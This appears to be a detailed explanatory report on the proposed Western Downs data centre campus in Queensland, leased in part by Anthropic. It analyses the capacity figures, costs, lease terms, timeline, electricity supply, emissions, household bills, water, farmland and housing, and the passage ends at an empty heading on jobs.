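Four buildings of 360 MW each total 1,440 MW, or 1.44 GW. The main planning, economic and transport documents use this figure, and the transport assessment calls it the "ultimate capacity" of the current proposal. Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026) said it was unclear what the figure measured and warned against treating it as IT capacity (the power for the computers alone). However, w.media's summary of the application and the developer's federal environmental referral both use it that way.

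The 2.16 GW figure has spread further because Reuters used it in its report on the lease. One possible source is an infrastructure report in the application, in which the engineering firm HDR planned the electrical system for six 360 MW buildings, or 2.16 GW in total. Real Estate Source's *Zerra files plans for $31b data centre campus* treats the two extra buildings as a possible later expansion. w.media asked the planning consultancy Urbis whether they were an expansion or a mistake, but had not received an answer when it published.

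Another possible explanation is that someone added up the substation ratings. Engineers rate a substation in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which measure the total electrical load its transformers can carry. The useful power it delivers, in megawatts, is usually somewhat lower. If each of the four buildings had a 540 MVA substation like the first, the total would be 2,160 MVA. The two sums give the same number because 540 is one and a half times 360, and six buildings are one and a half times four.

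| Figure | How it arises | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 360 MW | One building | Power for the computers in one stage |
| 1.44 GW | 4 × 360 MW | Power for the computers in the campus now before the council |
| 2.16 GW | 6 × 360 MW | Power for the computers in HDR's six-building design |
| 2.16 GVA | 4 × 540 MVA | Rating of four substations, including cooling, losses and any spare capacity |
| 3.24 GVA | 6 × 540 MVA | Total site demand in HDR's six-building design |

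MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026) describes a "peak capacity of 2.16 GW across four 360 MW data halls". Four 360 MW halls total only 1.44 GW, so both numbers can't refer to computers, but the description makes sense if 2.16 GW is the substations' combined rating. MacroBusiness also writes that the campus could draw up to 47 GWh a day. Engineers often assume that a site gets 0.9 MW of useful power from each MVA. On that assumption, four 540 MVA substations running at full capacity would deliver 46.7 GWh a day. The match suggests that the daily figure also came from the substations' rating, which would make it an upper limit rather than a forecast of use.

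For comparison with other data centres, 1.44 GW is the right figure. The council has no application for a fifth or sixth building.

### What the A$14.5 billion and A$31.9 billion cover

Urbis's economic assessment for the application puts the construction cost at A$14.5 billion, or about A$16 billion with goods and services tax. Real Estate Source describes the higher figure, A$31.9 billion, as the campus's reported value when fully built, and newspapers mostly round it to A$32 billion. Voltgrid News found both amounts in the press and could not reconcile them.

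Nobody has published a breakdown of the A$17.4 billion gap between the two figures. Two more buildings would not account for all of it, since increasing A$14.5 billion by half gives only about A$21.8 billion. The rest might be land, interest, electrical equipment and some of the computing hardware. It is unlikely to include all of the AI chips, because enough chips to use 1.44 GW would probably cost several times as much. "Value" could also mean the price an investor would pay for the finished and leased campus, which a developer hopes will be well above the cost of building it.

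The construction cost is about A$10 million per megawatt. The upper estimate in Anthropic's July tender was higher, at A$21.6 billion for 1.4 GW, or about A$15 million per megawatt. That falls between the two published costs for Western Downs, so it does not show which is more realistic.

Neither amount is a sum that Anthropic has agreed to invest, since it would be a tenant.

### The developer and its partners

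Zerra DC, which belongs to the investment firm AGP, develops and operates large data centre campuses in Australia and elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific. Baxtel's *Zerra DC Files Plans For Large Data Center Campus In Queensland, Australia* reports that Zerra raised $127 million from the Indian lender Tata Capital for a campus in Navi Mumbai. Zerra is also planning a A$1.1 billion data centre at a former Ford factory in Melbourne. Western Downs would cost about thirteen times as much to build as the Melbourne project, which helps to explain why Zerra has partners.

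One partner is Australian Data Centres, which Voltgrid News describes as controlled by Dexus, a listed Australian property group. *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026) calls the company only "Dexus-backed". The other partner is Macquarie Capital, the advisory and investment arm of the Australian bank Macquarie. It is unclear how the three would divide ownership and costs, or which would run the buildings, though Data Center Map lists Zerra as the operator of all four.

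Voltgrid News names Zerra, Macquarie Capital and Australian Data Centres as members of the consortium developing the campus and Anthropic as its tenant. Reuters also reported a lease. At least one news agency report called the campus a joint venture with Anthropic, which would make Anthropic a part-owner that shared the construction risk and any profit from the other three buildings. The term "joint venture" probably described the three developers, and Anthropic was included by mistake.

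A separate deal may have added to the confusion. In August Anthropic announced a partnership with Macquarie Asset Management, another arm of the same bank, and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, to build data centres for Anthropic alone through a new company called Theseus Infrastructure. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) explains that the investors will own Theseus and supply most of the equity, while Anthropic pays rent under long contracts. The data centres will be in the United States, so the deal provides no money for Queensland. It does show that Anthropic prefers to rent purpose-built sites even when it has a close relationship with the owner.

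### The terms of the lease

Anthropic's Australian subsidiary signed the deal on 16 September 2026. Dexus told investors about it the same day in a notice titled *Australian Data Centres - Western Downs Digital Park* (2026).

The lease covers only the first stage. If that means building 1A, as the staging in the application suggests, Anthropic has signed for 360 MW, a quarter of the campus. Headlines that gave it 1.44 or 2.16 GW reported the capacity of the whole site as Anthropic's share. The 360 MW would be about a quarter of the 1.4 GW that Anthropic sought in its July tender, so it may still be looking for more than 1 GW elsewhere, or may hope to take the later buildings too.

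Even so, 360 MW would be one of the largest data centre contracts in the country. Allens' *Built to scale* gives the record as 555 MW, which CDC Data Centres secured in 2026. The previous record, set in April, was 250 MW.

The lease is conditional, and Sean reported on 26 November that its conditions had not yet been met. One is foreign investment approval, which Voltgrid News listed as outstanding two days later. Planning permission is almost certainly another in practice, however the lease is worded, because the consortium cannot hand over a building that it has no legal permission to build.

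It is also unclear who would bear the loss of money already spent if a condition failed. The developer usually would, though large tenants sometimes agree to cover part of the cost in return for an early opening date. Anthropic offered in its tender to share the development risk only where a partner had not yet secured a site, and Zerra already had the landowner's consent to apply. The consortium therefore probably has more to lose at this stage than Anthropic, which would mainly lose time.

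The lease should help the consortium borrow, despite Anthropic's low credit rating. On average, each building would cost about A$3.6 billion to construct, and the first is likely to cost more because it comes with roads and grid equipment that the others will share. Banks will also want to know who might lease the other three buildings, which have no announced tenant.

### The premier's announcement

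Queensland premier David Crisafulli announced the deal in the state parliament a few hours after the signing. He called it a "historic agreement" for Anthropic's first Australian data centre and promised it would bring jobs, add energy to the grid and respect the community. He expected the park to open the following year, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026). Reuters could not reach Anthropic for comment.

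Crisafulli spoke as if the campus were settled, although the council had received the application only a month earlier and the public could still object. The next day AAP's *Boom or bust?* (2026) described the state government and the regional council as keen to proceed, while local farmers worried about energy and water. Less than eleven weeks later the state government told the council to hold off on its decision.

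The promise to add energy to the grid depends on contracts for new wind, solar or storage projects, because the lease itself is for a data centre, which uses power.

### Inference, and the call for slower AI development

A source told Reuters that Anthropic would use the campus for inference and not training, according to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*. Li Jia describes the same Reuters report on Wallstreetcn in *边喊"AI放缓"边扩张算力？* ("Expanding computing power while calling for an AI slowdown?"), but says the campus is "mainly" for inference. Anthropic has not confirmed either version, and the same building could do both.

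The data centre could serve users from this location with little delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a request from Brisbane would take little more than a millisecond to travel 250 km. Claude takes far longer than that to write an answer. Users in Sydney, or in much of Asia, would hardly notice the distance either.

Using the campus only for inference would probably avoid both the copyright problem and the proposed conditions on training. The choice between inference and training is also relevant to a complaint about the timing of the signing. Days earlier, Amodei had urged AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, citing the danger of misuse. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the call. Li raised the apparent contradiction as a question in the headline.

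The coverage of the lease includes no explanation from Anthropic of how it fits with Amodei's call for slower gains in capability. The two appear compatible, since Amodei did not call for fewer people to use the existing models. A company could stop improving its best model and still need more data centres as it gained customers.

The distinction is less sharp in practice, because AI companies now improve their models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding the successes, a process in which most of the computing is inference. Revenue from serving users also pays for the next model. A 360 MW building would therefore help Anthropic develop models faster if it chose to, even if no training run took place in Queensland. But the company would have begun negotiating the lease well before Amodei's statement, so the timing is weak evidence of whether the statement was sincere.

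### Whether the first building could open in 2027

Reuters reported that the campus would begin operating in phases from 2027, and Sean writes that Anthropic hopes to start using it that year. The application allows four to six years to build all four stages. Each stage would take 12 to 18 months if they were built one after another, but they would more likely overlap, which gives each one longer.

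Two smaller data centres in Sydney give an idea of how long data centres normally take to build. The property investor Starwood Capital and its partners planned a 62 MW centre at Minchinbury that already had planning approval. According to Vietnam Investment Review's *Starwood, Doma and Telstra InfraCo announce 62MW AI data centre*, they expected to start construction in early 2026 and finish about two years later, in early 2028. Macquarie Data Centres, a separate business from Macquarie Capital, completed the outer structure of a 47 MW building in December 2025. Sandhu (2025), in *Treasurer 'Tops Out' Macquarie Data Centres' newest 47MW AI and cloud data centre*, gives September 2026 as its scheduled opening, which left about nine months to fit it out.

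Western Downs cannot match these dates. The state's pause of 60 business days runs to about the end of February 2027. If the council approved the campus and work began immediately afterwards, ten months of the year would remain. Fitting out would take nine months at the pace of the Macquarie building, which would leave the builders one month to clear the site, pour the foundations and put up a structure with 36,000 square metres of floor space. They would also have to bring a new substation into service, on a rural site without town water.

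A large building does not take proportionately longer than a small one, because more crews can work at once. Prefabricated parts save time, and a data centre can open one hall while builders finish the next. Zerra could also have ordered transformers and other items with long delivery times before it had permission, at its own risk. These factors could bring a first hall into use during 2028. At Minchinbury's pace, a start in March 2027 would lead to an opening in early 2029, and the whole campus would be complete between 2031 and 2033.

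An opening in 2027 is therefore unrealistic for the full 360 MW and very unlikely for any part of it. The date was doubtful even when Crisafulli announced it, because an approval in October 2026 would have left about 14 months, well short of the two years planned for a building one-sixth the size.

### Other Anthropic sites in Australia

By early December 2026, Western Downs was the only Australian data centre site for which Anthropic was known to have signed a contract. Its approach to New South Wales for up to 5 GW had not led to a known contract, and none of the five companies named in the July tender had announced Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic had also not announced its own investment in any Australian wind farm, solar farm, battery or power line. The energy part of the investments it was "exploring" in April depends for now on Zerra's energy purchases for the campus.

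## Where the electricity would come from and who would pay

Zerra plans to run the Western Downs campus on electricity from the National Electricity Market. The campus would connect at the Braemar substation to the network of Powerlink, the state-owned company that runs Queensland's high-voltage lines. Voltgrid News reports that Zerra puts the region's existing generation and storage at about 5.4 GW. That is nearly four times what the computers would draw, but part of the total is storage, and the plants already supply other customers.

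According to w.media, there are four gas-fired plants close to the site, one about 1.6 km away, and Craze places the campus next to the coal-fired Kogan Creek power station. The location keeps the connection short, but it does not determine whose electricity the campus buys. A grid customer can sign a contract with a wind farm hundreds of kilometres away even if most of its current comes from a nearby plant.

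Zerra's planning documents describe a phased strategy that would combine electricity from nearby generators with capacity on the transmission network. That could mean contracts with solar farms, the gas plants, or both.

### What Zerra has promised and what it has signed

Zerra's fullest statement on power appears in AltEnergy's *Three data centre projects in three states, with three differing power plans* (2026). Zerra intends to supply the campus in a way that "avoids adverse impacts on consumer power prices", including by supporting contracts for new renewable generation and firming capacity in Queensland "as the project grows". AltEnergy took that last phrase to mean that the campus would at first draw on the existing grid without supporting any new renewables. Zerra could still sign a contract before the first building opens, but it has not promised to.

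| Part of the supply | Zerra's plan | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Connection at Braemar | Zerra pays the full cost | A public statement |
| Everyday electricity | Bought from the National Electricity Market | No supplier named |
| New wind and solar | Power purchase agreements | No generator named |
| New firming capacity | Supported as the campus grows | No project named |
| On-site batteries | Included in the first stage | Part of the application, which has no approval |
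| On-site gas plant | Not ruled out | No size or date given |

The claim that Zerra would use power purchase agreements comes from a Reuters report in September. Kanchwala wrote only that Reuters expected Zerra to use them. Li relayed the same report more firmly and added that Zerra would not pass its connection costs on to existing customers. Having only an intention to buy is normal at this stage, since few developers would commit to 15 years of electricity before their project is approved.

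Other companies in Australia have gone further. In June, Firmus signed a 12-year agreement for 600 MW of firm electricity for a planned South Australian expansion, according to AltEnergy. The deal supports a new battery there. Microsoft has a 15-year agreement to buy power from a 300 MW solar farm in New South Wales, according to PV Tech's *Greenpeace warns AI data centre rollout threatens to derail Australia’s clean energy*. Greenpeace argued that such contracts still do too little to ensure that the power comes from generation that would not otherwise have been built.

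A power purchase agreement is usually a financial contract. Suppose Zerra agrees to pay a solar farm A$60 per megawatt-hour. If the wholesale price at midday is A$10, Zerra pays the farm A$50, and if the price is A$90, the farm pays Zerra A$30. The farm's income is steady, so a bank will lend against it. But the campus still needs electricity after sunset, when the farm produces nothing and the wholesale price may be A$200, so Zerra has a commercial reason to buy firming too, whatever the law requires.

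### Whether Anthropic has invested in energy

In April Anthropic said it was exploring investments in data centres and energy in Australia (The Standard, *AI giant Anthropic says exploring Australia data centre investments*). Eight months later it has signed a lease, but it has not named an Australian generator or battery that it is paying for.

Anthropic will also be a tenant in the American partnership that Macquarie (2026) announced in August, and according to Dina, it "covers the local electricity bill" there. If the Queensland lease is similar, Anthropic will pay for the power it uses, and its payments could support Zerra's contracts with new wind and solar farms.

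A contract to buy a new generator's electricity would be a real contribution, because the generator needs a buyer its lenders trust. Those lenders would be exposed to Anthropic's low credit rating, as Zerra's own lenders will be. Either Anthropic or Zerra could sign the contract. Anthropic could point to a particular wind or solar farm as its energy investment if it signed, but if Zerra did, outsiders would find it hard to see Anthropic's contribution unless the companies published it.

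### How much electricity the campus would use

The computers in all four buildings can draw 1.44 GW, so running constantly at full power they would use 34.6 GWh a day, or 12.6 TWh a year. MacroBusiness gives a higher figure of up to 47 GWh a day and compares it with about 170 GWh for the whole of Queensland.

| Load running constantly | GWh a day | TWh a year | Share of 170 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|
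| First building's computers, 360 MW | 8.6 | 3.2 | 5% |
| Four buildings' computers, 1.44 GW | 34.6 | 12.6 | 20% |
| Reported maximum for the campus, 1.96 GW | 47.0 | 17.2 | 28% |
| Six buildings' computers, 2.16 GW | 51.8 | 18.9 | 30% |

The second and third rows probably explain why the press has reported two different shares. The summary of Hannam (2026), in *Bowen test*, cites analysts who expected the campus to take up to a fifth of the state's grid, which matches the share for the computers alone. MacroBusiness's "quarter" matches the higher figure, which seems to come from the substations' rating.

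*State tells council to pause development decision on Western Downs Digital Park* (Howland, 2026) puts the campus's maximum demand at 3.24 GW, but that figure matches the six-building design and is too high for the four buildings now before the council.

Actual use could be above or below 12.6 TWh. If cooling and losses added 30%, the campus would use 16.4 TWh at full power. If the computers averaged 75% of their capacity, this would fall to 12.3 TWh, so 12.6 TWh is a reasonable working figure for a finished, busy campus. The first building would use about a quarter of that amount.

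The figure for Queensland is less certain. At 170 GWh a day, the state would use 62 TWh a year. AEMO estimates that data centres use about 5 TWh, or roughly 3% of the total, which implies around 170 TWh for the whole market. Queensland would then use more than a third of the market's electricity with about a quarter of its people. Heavy industry explains some of the difference. Rooftop solar may also contribute. The 3% refers to electricity supplied through the grid, according to SolarQuotes, an Australian solar website, but the 170 GWh may include what households generate and use themselves.

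If the state takes closer to 140 GWh a day from the grid, the computers in the four buildings alone would increase that demand by a quarter. The share MacroBusiness reported is therefore about right as an upper estimate for the whole campus, but the building Anthropic has leased would add only 5% or 6%.

The campus would use 12.6 TWh a year, two and a half times as much as all the data centres in the market use now and more than a third of the 33.7 TWh that AEMO expects them to use in the year to June 2036. AEMO weights each proposal by its chance of going ahead, so a full campus at Western Downs would probably use more power than planners have allowed for in Queensland.

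### How much new wind or solar would match it

A wind or solar farm's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum. To match a steady load over a year, the farm's capacity must equal the load divided by the capacity factor. Assume 25% for solar and 35% for wind, which are round figures for good Australian sites:

- Solar alone: 1.44 GW ÷ 0.25 = 5.8 GW
- Wind alone: 1.44 GW ÷ 0.35 = 4.1 GW
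- Half the energy from each: 2.9 GW of solar and 2.1 GW of wind, or 4.9 GW in total

The campus would need 7.2 GW of solar capacity assuming a capacity factor of 20%, or 4.8 GW assuming 30%.

Open Electricity's *Western Downs* describes the 400 MW Western Downs Green Power Hub, in the same district, as the largest operating solar farm in Australia. Matching the full campus with solar would take about 14 more farms of that size. Anthropic's first building would need 1.4 GW of solar, or between three and four such farms. On the same assumptions, Microsoft's 300 MW contract would cover about a fifth of the first building's use.

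Under the planned national law, the campus would need 12.6 million REGO certificates a year to match 12.6 TWh in full, including about 3.2 million for the first building. If the government required only 70%, the example the AEMC used, the campus would need 8.8 million.

Zerra would not have to build all this at once, because the campus would grow in stages. But Riley, in *Chris Bowen’s embarrassing backdown as green data dream takes major blow*, expects some data centres to open before their renewable projects do, and a developer would lengthen that gap if it waited for the campus to grow before signing contracts.

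### What happens after dark

Suppose Zerra bought the output of 5.8 GW of solar farms and the certificates matched its use exactly over the year. At noon on a clear day, the farms might produce well over 5 GW, of which the computers would use 1.44 GW. The rest would go to other customers or be wasted. At 7 pm in winter, the farms would produce nothing, but the computers would still need 1.44 GW.

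If solar covered ten hours a day, the campus would need 20.2 GWh from other sources for the remaining fourteen. Coal is still Queensland's largest source of electricity at night, and gas, wind, hydro and batteries provide the rest. A wind contract would reduce the gap because wind farms also produce at night, but their output varies from night to night.

Batteries can move some of the midday surplus to the evening. The Western Downs Green Power Hub is getting a battery that can deliver 845 MW and store 2,300 MWh. More than half of that storage belongs to a third stage that the owner has committed to but is not yet operating, according to Open Electricity's *Western Downs 3*. The finished battery would store as much energy as the campus's computers use in 1.6 hours, but it could not run them alone because they draw 1.44 GW. At full output, it would last about 2.7 hours.

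Covering the whole fourteen-hour night would take the storage of nearly nine such batteries, before losses, compared with two and a half for the four hours around the evening peak. A developer could therefore avoid adding to the peak at much lower cost than using clean power all night.

Neither arrangement would cover several cloudy and windless days in a row. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a mostly renewable system needs backup generation for the few days a year when renewables cannot meet demand. In Queensland, that backup would probably be gas. State-owned CS Energy and the pipeline company APA plan to open a 400 MW gas plant beside Kogan Creek in 2028, according to Power Technology. The plant would be just large enough to power the computers in Anthropic's building, but too small to run the cooling as well if cooling added 30% to the computers' demand.

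### Gas on the site

Howland reports that Zerra has not ruled out building its own gas plant at the campus. Such a plant could power the computers during a long outage. If it also ran every day, the campus would draw much less power from the grid but would produce its own emissions.

Federal rules would probably prevent gas from being a data centre's only source of electricity. Bowen said a centre that used only gas would not be allowed to register, according to NT Independent's *Bowen says gas-only NT data centres will not meet new rules*. He still recognised a role for gas, so the planned law might accept an on-site gas plant as firm supply alongside new renewables.

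Data centre demand is already encouraging proposals for gas plants elsewhere. Renew Economy reports that EnergyAustralia nearly doubled the size of its planned Marulan gas generator because of this demand. The new generation that a data centre brings to the grid can therefore be gas, and the premier's promise that the deal would "add energy" does not rule this out.

### Emissions

Zerra's federal environmental referral did not address power demand or emissions, according to Voltgrid News, which cites the property news site Mingtiandi. Emissions can be roughly estimated by assuming that a coal plant emits about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a gas plant about 0.5 tonnes.

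If coal supplied all 12.6 TWh, the campus would cause about 11.4 million tonnes of emissions a year. With gas, the total would be 6.3 million tonnes. Both totals apply if Zerra adds no clean generation, and the coal total is close to the worst possible.

If solar farms generated as much electricity in a year as the campus used, the campus would still take about 7.4 TWh from the grid at night. This would cause 6.6 million tonnes of emissions if it all came from coal. In the daytime, the solar farms would send the same amount of surplus energy to other customers. If all of that surplus replaced coal power, it would prevent 6.6 million tonnes of emissions and cancel out those from the night. If the grid could use only half of the surplus, the campus would still add 3.3 million tonnes a year, despite holding a certificate for every megawatt-hour it used.

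How much of the surplus would be useful depends on the rest of the grid. Queensland already has many rooftop solar panels, so additional solar power at noon often competes with theirs. *Getting the balance right* (2025), a report for the government's Clean Energy Finance Corporation (CEFC), treats data centres as a nearly constant load that can use daytime renewable power the grid would otherwise waste. However, the same load makes fossil-fuel plants generate more at night.

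Environmental groups have mostly criticised the prospect of data centres running without new renewables. The Climate Council ranked Western Downs as the most polluting data centre proposal in the country, according to Howland. Its size alone would put it near the top of any such ranking unless it had its own clean supply. The Queenslander's *Dirty data* (2026) reports an analysis finding that nine proposed data centres could pollute as much as three coal-fired power stations "if not managed correctly". Emissions from the same building could be several times higher or lower depending on its electricity contracts.

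### Reliability

A load of 1.44 GW is about a fifth of Queensland's average demand, based on MacroBusiness's figure. The state's power stations could supply it during many hours of the year, but the grid has little capacity to spare on hot evenings, when air conditioners are running and solar output has fallen.

The campus could help by using less electricity at those times. Anthropic cannot delay most inference, but it might be able to send some of it to data centres elsewhere. At 7 pm in Brisbane it is the middle of the night in California, when American users need less computing and data centres there may have spare capacity. Responses would take slightly longer, and customers that require their data to stay in Australia could not have their requests sent overseas. Neither Zerra nor Anthropic has promised a specific reduction at Western Downs.

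Sudden disconnection is a separate danger. If a voltage dip made all four buildings switch to battery power, Western Downs alone could drop almost as much load as the 60 data centres did in the 2024 Virginia incident. The AEMC's proposed rules on staying connected would therefore matter more here than at almost any other Australian data centre.

### What it would do to household bills

Crisafulli promised that the agreement would add energy to the grid. Jarrod Bleijie, the deputy premier, has since said that the government wants data centres to help lower power prices, according to Voltgrid News. Critics expect the opposite. Edis (2026), in *The Queensland LNP plan for coal-powered data centres could cost taxpayers*, warns that prices will rise for everyone unless data centres pay for new renewables and storage to cover their demand. (The LNP, or Liberal National Party, governs Queensland.)

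Critics expect this because of how the wholesale market sets prices. For each short period, AEMO accepts the cheapest offers first, and the offer from the last plant it needs sets the price for all of them. For example, if Queensland needs 8,000 MW one evening and plants offering A$100 or less can supply 8,500 MW, the price is at most A$100. If the campus adds 1,440 MW and no new supply has arrived, AEMO must call on a gas plant that offers at A$250. Every buyer in the wholesale market, including the retailers that serve households, then pays A$250.

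One such evening would not noticeably affect household bills, because retailers buy most of their electricity through advance contracts. But the cost of those contracts depends on the prices traders expect, so a lasting evening shortage would eventually raise bills.

New supply can reverse the effect if it runs at the right time. With 5.8 GW of new solar, the campus would supply more electricity than it used at noon, keeping the premier's promise for those hours. Prices would still rise in the evening, when households use much of their electricity. If Zerra also paid for enough storage to cover the evening peak, the campus need not raise evening prices and might lower daytime ones. Storage alone would not fulfil the promise to add energy, because a battery returns slightly less than it takes in.

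The timing of the new generation matters as much as the amount, because critics would be right about any years in which the campus was running but its new generators were not. Anthropic has promised to cover price increases in that situation in the United States, but it has not published a similar commitment for Queensland.

Like Charlton, Allens argues that data centres spread the cost of the grid over more customers, but at Western Downs the benefit would be small. On MacroBusiness's figure for the state, a full campus would increase the electricity carried on Powerlink's lines by about 20%. If Powerlink's costs stayed the same and it charged only by volume, the cost per megawatt-hour would fall by about 17%. But high-voltage transmission is a small part of a household bill. If it made up a tenth of the bill, the bill would fall by less than 2%. If wholesale electricity made up a third,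 a 5% rise in its price would cancel that saving.

The campus would connect directly to the transmission network, so it would probably pay nothing towards the larger cost of local poles and wires. Zerra has promised to pay for its connection, but that does not cover strengthening the main grid that other customers share. Who pays for that depends on the rule the AEMC is considering.

Electricity prices might rise somewhat even without the campus. The Grattan Institute argues that Australia is already building too little generation, transmission and storage, and would be even "if data centres went elsewhere". Adding a very large customer to a grid short of new supply still makes the shortage worse.

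Queensland's policies make the premier's promise harder to keep. Crisafulli vowed to fight the federal requirement for new renewables, according to The New Daily's *State to defy federal govt on rules for data centres* (2026). On 26 August the state parliament also barred certain solar, wind and battery projects from becoming "State strategic projects" (McCredie and Meurling, *Queensland strategic projects Bill passes, excludes renewables and data centres*, 2026). Developers of the excluded projects can still seek approval in other ways, but they cannot use the strategic projects route to build the supply the campus would need.

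The state may prefer to supply the campus from its own power stations. CS Energy, which owns Kogan Creek, could seek the exception for state-owned companies that Reid and colleagues describe. If its plants had spare output at night, supplying the campus could be cheap and would add little to prices. If they did not, the state would eventually have to build replacement supply for its other customers. Edis estimates that each new coal power station would cost taxpayers A$20 billion, which is more than the estimated cost of building the campus.

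## Water, farmland, housing and jobs

People who objected to the campus mostly cited water, electricity demand and prices, noise, road damage and pressure on housing, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* (2026). Supporters mostly cited jobs. The planning documents address concerns about cooling water convincingly, but address construction water, housing and employment less convincingly.

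### How air cooling saves water

Zerra plans to cool the computers with outside air. Liquid in sealed pipes carries heat from the equipment to coils outside. Fans blow air across the coils, and the cooled liquid flows back into the building. An evaporative system instead lets some water turn to vapour in a cooling tower, which removes a lot of heat but uses up that water.

The water saving at Western Downs would come from using air to remove heat from the closed cooling loop. A closed-loop system can still use a lot of water if the loop passes its heat to a tower that evaporates separate water.

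Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.67 kWh of heat. If the full campus used 12.6 TWh a year and removed all of that heat by evaporation, it would need about 19 gigalitres (19 billion litres) a year. That is nearly three times what Charlton said all Australian data centres used for cooling in 2024–25. A petition against another Queensland data centre, *NO DATA CENTRES IN IPSWICH*, cites an Infrastructure Australia estimate of 350 million to 2.2 billion litres a year for 100 MW. At that rate, 1.44 GW would need 5 to 32 gigalitres a year. These figures are reasonable for evaporative cooling but do not apply to the design before the council.

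Air cooling needs more electricity, especially in hot weather. On a dry 38°C afternoon, a cooling tower might bring water down to about 26°C, but a fan blowing over a dry coil can't cool the liquid below 38°C. If the equipment needs colder liquid, compressors have to chill it. Some recent AI chips can be cooled with liquid at about 45°C, which would reduce the need for compressors. If air cooling used extra electricity equal to 5% of the computers' power, the full campus would draw another 72 MW. The extra demand would be highest on hot days, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

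The fans also make noise. One building would have to move about 30,000 cubic metres of air a second to remove 360 MW of heat, if the air warms by 10°C. The plans also include backup generators, according to AAP's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026), and these are loud when running. The site's heavy-industry zoning is meant to keep it apart from homes, so fewer people should hear the noise.

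Zerra promises "100 per cent air-cooled technology" on its website, Craze reports, but w.media summarises the planning documents as proposing "primarily" air cooling. The difference could matter because one building relying on evaporation for an hour at full load would use about 540,000 litres, more than it is planned to use in a month. A binding limit on water use would remove this uncertainty.

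### How much water, and from where

The infrastructure assessment gives most of its water figures for one building, but Craze and some others reported them as campus totals. The table multiplies these figures by four to cover the whole campus. It uses kilolitres (kL, 1,000 litres) and megalitres (ML, a million litres).

| Use | One building | Four buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Running, per day | 16.5 kL | 66 kL |
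| Running, per year at that rate | 6.0 ML | 24 ML |
| Filling and flushing the cooling loop, once | 26.9 ML | 108 ML |
| Construction at its peak, per day | – | 322 kL, plus up to 200 kL for dust control and other work |

The assessment puts annual water use at 4.8 ML a building. This is less than 365 times the daily figure of 16.5 kL, so the daily figure may be for a busy day. Of the 16.5 kL, 10.6 kL would have to be fit to drink.

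The nearest town water main is about 15 km away. Zerra would rely first on rainwater, supplemented by recycled water and an existing dam. This looks feasible once the building is finished. A roof of 36,000 square metres would catch about 21.6 ML in a year with 600 mm of rain, roughly normal for the district, and 7.2 ML in a severe drought year with 200 mm. Either amount would cover the building's running needs if the tanks were large enough and losses small. A two-storey building would have half the roof area and could run short in the drought year.

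Supplying water for construction is harder, because the builders need it before there are roofs to collect rain. At the peak, they would use 522 kL a day, almost eight times as much as the finished campus. Filling the first cooling loop would also take more water than its building's roof would collect in a normal year.

The feedlot's water supply might cover the gap. If each animal drinks 50 litres a day, a full feedlot of 24,000 cattle drinks 1,200 kL a day, more than twice the peak construction demand. Replacing the feedlot with a data centre could leave more water for others in the district, depending on where the feedlot gets its water, whether the project could take over the supply, and whether the cattle move to another property nearby.

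Liza Balmain, a farmer who speaks for the group Save our Darling Downs, asked where the water would come from. She told AAP that several good seasons had made people complacent about drought, and that a larger population would also need water. The Ipswich petition's figures support her point about population. They imply that a household uses about 160 kL a year. If all 1,400 permanent workers brought new households to the district, those homes would use 224 ML a year, about nine times as much as the campus. Many recruits would already live there, so the real increase would be smaller.

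Towns in the region were already concerned about water supply. Western Downs Regional Council lobbies for a new bulk water source. Neighbouring Toowoomba's council voted unanimously in August to draft a policy against the use of drinking water in the operations of data centres on its network, according to w.media's *Queensland council moves to protect drinking water as data centre enquiries mount* (2026). That policy would not apply at Kogan, which is in another council's area.

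A gas-powered data centre proposed for the Northern Territory would need up to 2 GW of power and take 4 gigalitres of water a year from an aquifer, according to The Point (2026). Per unit of power, its design would use about 120 times as much water as is planned for Western Downs once running.

### The loss of farmland

The land at Kogan is a working cattle property, but it is not currently used for crops. A feedlot keeps animals in pens and brings feed to them, so it depends less on the soil than a grain farm does. Zerra can also fairly argue that it chose farmland already zoned for another purpose.

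Closing the feedlot would still affect agriculture, because local grain growers could lose a large customer unless the Wambo Cattle Company rebuilt elsewhere. If each animal ate 10 kg of feed a day, 24,000 cattle would eat about 88,000 tonnes a year.

Hamish McIntyre, president of the National Farmers' Federation, wants governments to weigh proposals to build data centres on productive farmland against their effects on food production, water and energy. His statement, in Beef Central, was about data centres generally. The same article reported that AgForce, Queensland's main farm lobby, had not yet settled a policy on data centres. Balmain's opposition is therefore not a formal position of the state's farmers.

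Albanese wants the planned national standards to stop data centres competing with new housing for land, which should be little problem for a campus on a remote feedlot. A requirement to keep data centres off prime farmland would be harder to meet, and the outcome would depend on how prime farmland is defined. A rule based on soil quality might permit the campus, particularly given its industrial zoning, but one protecting any productive farm would count against it.

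### Housing, roads and services

Zerra proposes a temporary village on the site for up to 1,500 construction workers, with its own recreational facilities. That matches the roughly 1,500 direct construction jobs in the application's economic assessment. If the village opened before most of the workers arrived, it would keep them largely out of the rental market. But Andrew Smith, the mayor of Western Downs, has said construction could create more than 2,000 jobs. If so, several hundred workers might need rooms in Dalby and other towns.

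The village would not house the permanent staff, who are forecast to number 1,400. If half of them moved to the district, they would need about 700 homes, a large addition for a town like Dalby, which has about 13,000 people. The first permanent staff would arrive while crews were still working on the later buildings. Landlords would gain from higher rents, at the expense of tenants whose wages had not risen.

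During the coal seam gas construction boom of the early 2010s, rents in towns in the district such as Chinchilla and Miles rose steeply, then fell once the crews left. If the jobs forecast is right, a data centre would keep more of its workforce after construction than the gas projects did, so rents might fall less sharply.

Workers in a village still need doctors, and families who move to the district need childcare. The council was already lobbying for better health and social services and more childcare workers. It also wants safer, better-maintained roads. At peak construction, the campus would add about 230 heavy-vehicle and 200 light-vehicle movements a day, including oversized loads. A private rail siding at Dalby, about 35 km away, might take some of the bulk materials, but that depends on a commercial agreement.

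### How many jobs

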